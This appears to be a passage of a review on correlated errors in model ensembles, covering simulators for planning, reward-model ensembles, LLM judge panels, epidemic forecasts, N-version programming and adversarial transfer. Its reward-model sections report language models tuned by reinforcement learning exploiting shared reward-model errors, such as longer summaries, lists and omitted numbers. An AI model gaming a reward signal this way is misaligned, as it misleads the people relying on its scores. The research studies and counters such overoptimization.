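Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a way to decide where new evidence is needed. They estimate the model's error on held-out recordings and multiply it by a measure of how much the planner's actions differ from the recorded ones. If a plan's predicted advantage is smaller than this product, they don't trust the prediction and collect new recordings of actions that are rare in the data. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, trusted decisions had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for untrusted ones. Kim and colleagues point out that running more simulations of the same plan can't replace new recordings, because it reduces random variation in the score but not the model's bias.

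Real trials are also noisy. If a gust of wind lowers the return of one trial by 2, every model seems to have overestimated the plan's return by 2, which looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two measurements of the true value with independent noise. For a robot, these could be two separate trials of each plan. Multiplying the errors measured in the two trials, then averaging the products over plans, removes the contribution of the noise.

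A third defense is to search less. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, the largest possible loss is the standard deviation of the score's error times a measure of how selective the search is. That measure is about 16 for taking the single best of 256 plans, but only 1.7 for choosing at random among the best 64 of them. The guaranteed gain over a random choice is largest at an intermediate level of selectivity. If the standard deviation of the error is at least as large as that of the scores themselves, no level of selectivity guarantees any gain.

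Searching less also means missing good plans, as the block-pushing result shows. It is worthwhile if extreme errors are common, but if they are very rare, Kwa and colleagues' result suggests that more search keeps improving the true outcome. The stopping rule also requires an estimate of the error's size. If that estimate is based on disagreement between models, it will be too low whenever the models share errors, and the planner will search too much when stopping early matters most.

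## How often models share errors, and what makes them differ

All three models overrated plan D because they were trained only on data from dry floors. How much this matters depends on how often separately built models make the same mistake. Few robotics papers have measured that, and most of the evidence comes from language models, epidemic forecasts and ordinary software.

### Ensembles of reward models

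The most relevant experiments let an optimizer search against an ensemble of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model to give the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well. A reward model replaces human judgment much as a simulator replaces the world, and tuning can exploit its errors in the same way.

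Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. Human judgments of millions of answers would have cost too much, so they used a larger reward model to label the training pairs and treated its scores as the truth. The five smaller models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same pairs. They differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

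One optimizer generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With flipped labels, the true score eventually fell as the number of answers grew when the optimizer chose by the ensemble's average, but not when it chose by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus half the variance. The ensembles' final scores were up to 75% above the average result for a single reward model with flipped labels, and up to 30% above it with clean labels.

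Exploitation was harder to prevent with the other optimizer, which used reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, and ended it once Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably limited performance.

This design can't reveal errors that come from the labels. If the large model overrated long-winded answers, the five small ones could learn to do the same, and the experiment would count those answers as good.

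Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preference labels from people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models, training each from scratch on general text and changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

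A still larger reward model judged the chosen summaries against those of the untuned language model. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those picked by an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and those picked by one with different pretraining seeds won 90%. Reward models that share their pretraining tend to overrate the same answers, so combining them does little to correct those errors. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was not the best rule here.

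Reinforcement learning still found exploits that even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded.

| What the reward models scored | What the tuned language model did | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | Wrote its answers as lists | About 50% of answers, against 8% in the human-labeled data |
| Quality of summaries | Wrote longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Quality of summaries | Copied more from the source text | Copied text doubled |
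| Factual accuracy of summaries | Wrote shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| Factual accuracy of summaries | Left out numbers | Share of summaries with numbers fell rapidly |

The lists are the oddest case because they were equally common in the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. People did have slight preferences about length and copying, which tuning exaggerated. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree about borderline answers but not about answers far from the labeled data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Plan D fails for the same reason.

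Both experiments are dated, since their ensembles used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. Afrin and Shihab report a newer audit, in which a small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 school math problems and a panel of judges picked one. Math answers are either right or wrong, so correctness did not depend on another model's judgment. They tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. Going from one judge to five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced how much the panel overrated its pick. No other way of combining the five scores was measurably better than averaging at finding correct answers. The full panel was still right on only about 10% of the test problems, although roughly 40% had a correct answer among the 32. Because the audit used one task and a weak model to write the answers,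 the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Shared errors when nobody is searching

Other studies measure how often models err together on ordinary questions.

| Models | Measure | Observed | Expected with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 simulators of survey respondents | Share of error variance in common | 58% | 17% |
| 71 language models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
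| 349 language models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| 9 language-model judges | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 9.1% | 0.02% |

The first row comes from Zerhoudi. Even if the six simulators' errors were unrelated, their average would keep a sixth of the variance, which is the 17%. By the variance formula in the previous section, 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two simulators' errors, so averaging the six reduces variance only about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would. About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it would not affect a choice between countries.

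The next two rows come from multiple-choice tests analyzed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Two models agreed more on their wrong answers when both were more accurate. This may be because the questions that accurate models still get wrong have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, rather than because better models reason more alike. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

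Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

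Epidemic forecasts are closer to simulators, since they predict how a system will change. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, discuss 28 models that forecast COVID-19 for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2020 and 2021. The median model had 13% less error than a baseline that repeats the latest value, the best had 33% less, and the combined forecast had 34% less. Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each 5% better than the baseline, would together have been 97% better.

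That figure is too high. It divides the average absolute error by 28, but independence divides the variance by 28, and the typical error only by its square root, about 5.3. The ideal improvement is therefore about 82%, which still leaves a large gap. Correlation can explain most of it. In a subset of the models, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60. For 28 models as good as the median one, that correlation implies an improvement of 32%, close to the 34% observed. (The correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the 34% from forecasts of deaths, so the match may be partly luck.)

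None of these studies involved an optimizer, so they can't show how often one would find an error that every ensemble member shares. The average correlation between models' errors may not hold for the answers that a search picks out, where it could be higher or lower. Eisenstein and colleagues found that tuning a language model against one reward model made the reward models agree less about its answers, so a search can also lead to answers on which an ensemble gives more warning.

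### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers once hoped that separating the teams would make their errors independent. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and survived mainly in safety-critical work because each extra version cost so much.

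*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions without working together, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports this result.

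Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. If two versions are written separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on them 10% of the time, independently of the others, while the rest never cause a failure. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent overall, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the actual rate is one in 10,000. A majority vote among three versions fails on about 0.28 inputs in 1,000, which is still better than a single version but about 90 times worse than if failures were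 independent overall.

Difficulty doesn't explain all the errors that Kohli's judges shared. Sorting the sentences by how much people disagreed about them accounted for at most a third of the panel's shortfall. But language models may not find the same sentences difficult as people do.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson reply in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system has to be extremely reliable, no feasible experiment can establish that its versions fail independently. By the 3/N rule for tests with no failures, showing that joint failures occur less than once in a billion tests takes about three billion tests without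 one.

Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code notes that people are experimenting with this again. The figures on shared wrong answers suggest that using a different model for each version may not be enough to make the bugs independent.

### Inputs that fool several networks

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that many adversarial images also fooled networks with different designs and networks trained on a separate half of the data, an effect called transfer. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that the data contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and that separately trained networks learn the same ones, so changing those patterns can fool them all.

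Transfer is close to the problem a planner faces, because an attacker is also an optimizer. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test, checking whether any small change to an image could fool two networks at once. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to recognize clothing. The networks in each group had the same design and training data but different random starts. For every pair in a group, they took 200 images that both networks classified correctly and set six limits on how much each pixel could change. They then ran a verifier, a program that either finds a change within the limit that fools both networks or proves that none exists.

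The verifier found such an image in 49,978 of 108,000 searches (31% of those on digits and 61% of those on clothing). The best ordinary attack, which follows the gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes most increase the error), found one in only 27,703 of the same searches. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that two networks share no errors.

The two networks can make different mistakes on the same input. In one example, one network classified an altered 9 as a 2 and the other classified it as a 7, so their disagreement would still have given a warning. However, a planner searches for a plan that every ensemble member scores highly, which rules out this kind of disagreement.

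### Whether agreement confirms a result

Philosophers of science have argued about the same issue since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins defended using several simplified models of one system. Every such model contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example was a prediction, supported by several quite different models, that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

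Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 to treating agreement among models as evidence that a result is true. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must be true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, it isn't clear why their agreement should count as evidence. The models may agree only because they share an assumption. Orzack and Sober also asked what "independent" could mean for models that describe the same system.

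Levins replied that the models are meant to share a core of well-supported assumptions and differ in their simplifications. Agreement then shows that the result comes from the core. This is a good defense if there is separate evidence for the core. For plan D, the core is the assumption that the floor is dry.

When simulators' errors share a cause, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose three simulators each approve a safe plan 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, approval by all three multiplies the odds that the plan is safe by 4.5³, or about 91. If half of each simulator's wrong approvals instead come from a single cause that affects all three at once, unanimous approval multiplies the odds by only about 7, and adding more simulators with the same flaw could not raise that above 10.

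In 2011, Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among the climate models of the time made a prediction likely to be true, should substantially raise scientists' confidence in it, or made the evidence for it more secure. Each inference is valid under certain conditions, but Parker concluded that nobody had shown those conditions to hold for those models. The predictions may still have been right, since observations and basic physics also supported them.

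### Ways to make members differ

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to make models differ, and the reward-model results suggest that it helps more when done earlier in training. But a new seed can't add information that is missing from the data.

Using different data can make models' errors differ. Most of the COVID-19 models relied on the same counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and only a few used anything else, such as travel patterns or wastewater. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend rewarding forecasters for using new data sources, though they don't test the idea. Splitting one dataset among the ensemble's members is a weaker substitute, and Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all the data because training on less made the reward models less accurate.

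A less accurate model can improve an ensemble if its errors are less correlated with those of the other models. If two models' errors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the average of the two models has an error variance of 0.95. Replacing one with a model whose errors have variance 1.5 but are uncorrelated with the other's reduces this to 0.625. A forecasting contest that ranks models only by their individual accuracy would discourage that replacement.

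Using models with different designs or developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two collections, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8, both small next to the 42% average. The three most closely correlated pairs among Kohli's judges each came from two different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Changing the wording of the question made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

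Physics engines may differ more than language models do, because engineers choose how each engine calculates contact and motion. PolySim's policies often failed when moved from one engine to another, which suggests that the engines have many errors they don't share. However, adding engines to the training brought only a small gain over training on the best single engine.

Engineers can also look for joint errors and choose members that have few of them. Amir and colleagues gave each network a uniqueness score,

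1 − average share of images on which it and another member can be fooled together.

They then replaced a member with a low score by one of the spare networks. The new ensembles resisted small changes to more of the 200 randomly chosen test images than the originals did, and swapping in a less unique network had the opposite effect. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in both cases, so a normal test would not have shown which ensemble was safer. Verification time limits the method. Checking a pair of digit networks usually took seconds, but 35% of the checks on an ensemble of five were unfinished after 24 hours.

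Correcting for correlation after training is harder. Kohli weighted the judges by how their errors correlate, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest penalizing any model during training if its errors resemble the ensemble's. This penalty requires known outcomes, so it can only make the models differ where there are data.

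### Testing for errors in common

A planner can test an ensemble against a model that took no part in the search. Eisenstein and colleagues used two such judges: a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, and a general language model that had not seen them. The general model revealed more exploitation, with answers getting worse as tuning went further, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they used one language model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

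Held-out judges can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared how two judges from different model families ranked answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where there was no answer key to check which judge was right. A held-out simulator also loses its value as it is reused, just as test draws do.

Measurements of the real system avoid this problem if they cover the right conditions. Zerhoudi's survey correction worked best on questions where the error was nearly the same in all seven countries used to estimate it, reducing the average error in the other five by 0.123. Where the error varied most between countries, the reduction was only 0.019. Before trusting a correction, an engineer could likewise check whether the simulator's error is stable across the floors already measured.

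Such measurements can show that a shared error exists with far less data than they need to guarantee that it is small. Afrin and Shihab used pairs of answers with known correctness to derive a statistical limit on how far a search could exploit their panel. With 80 pairs, the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.
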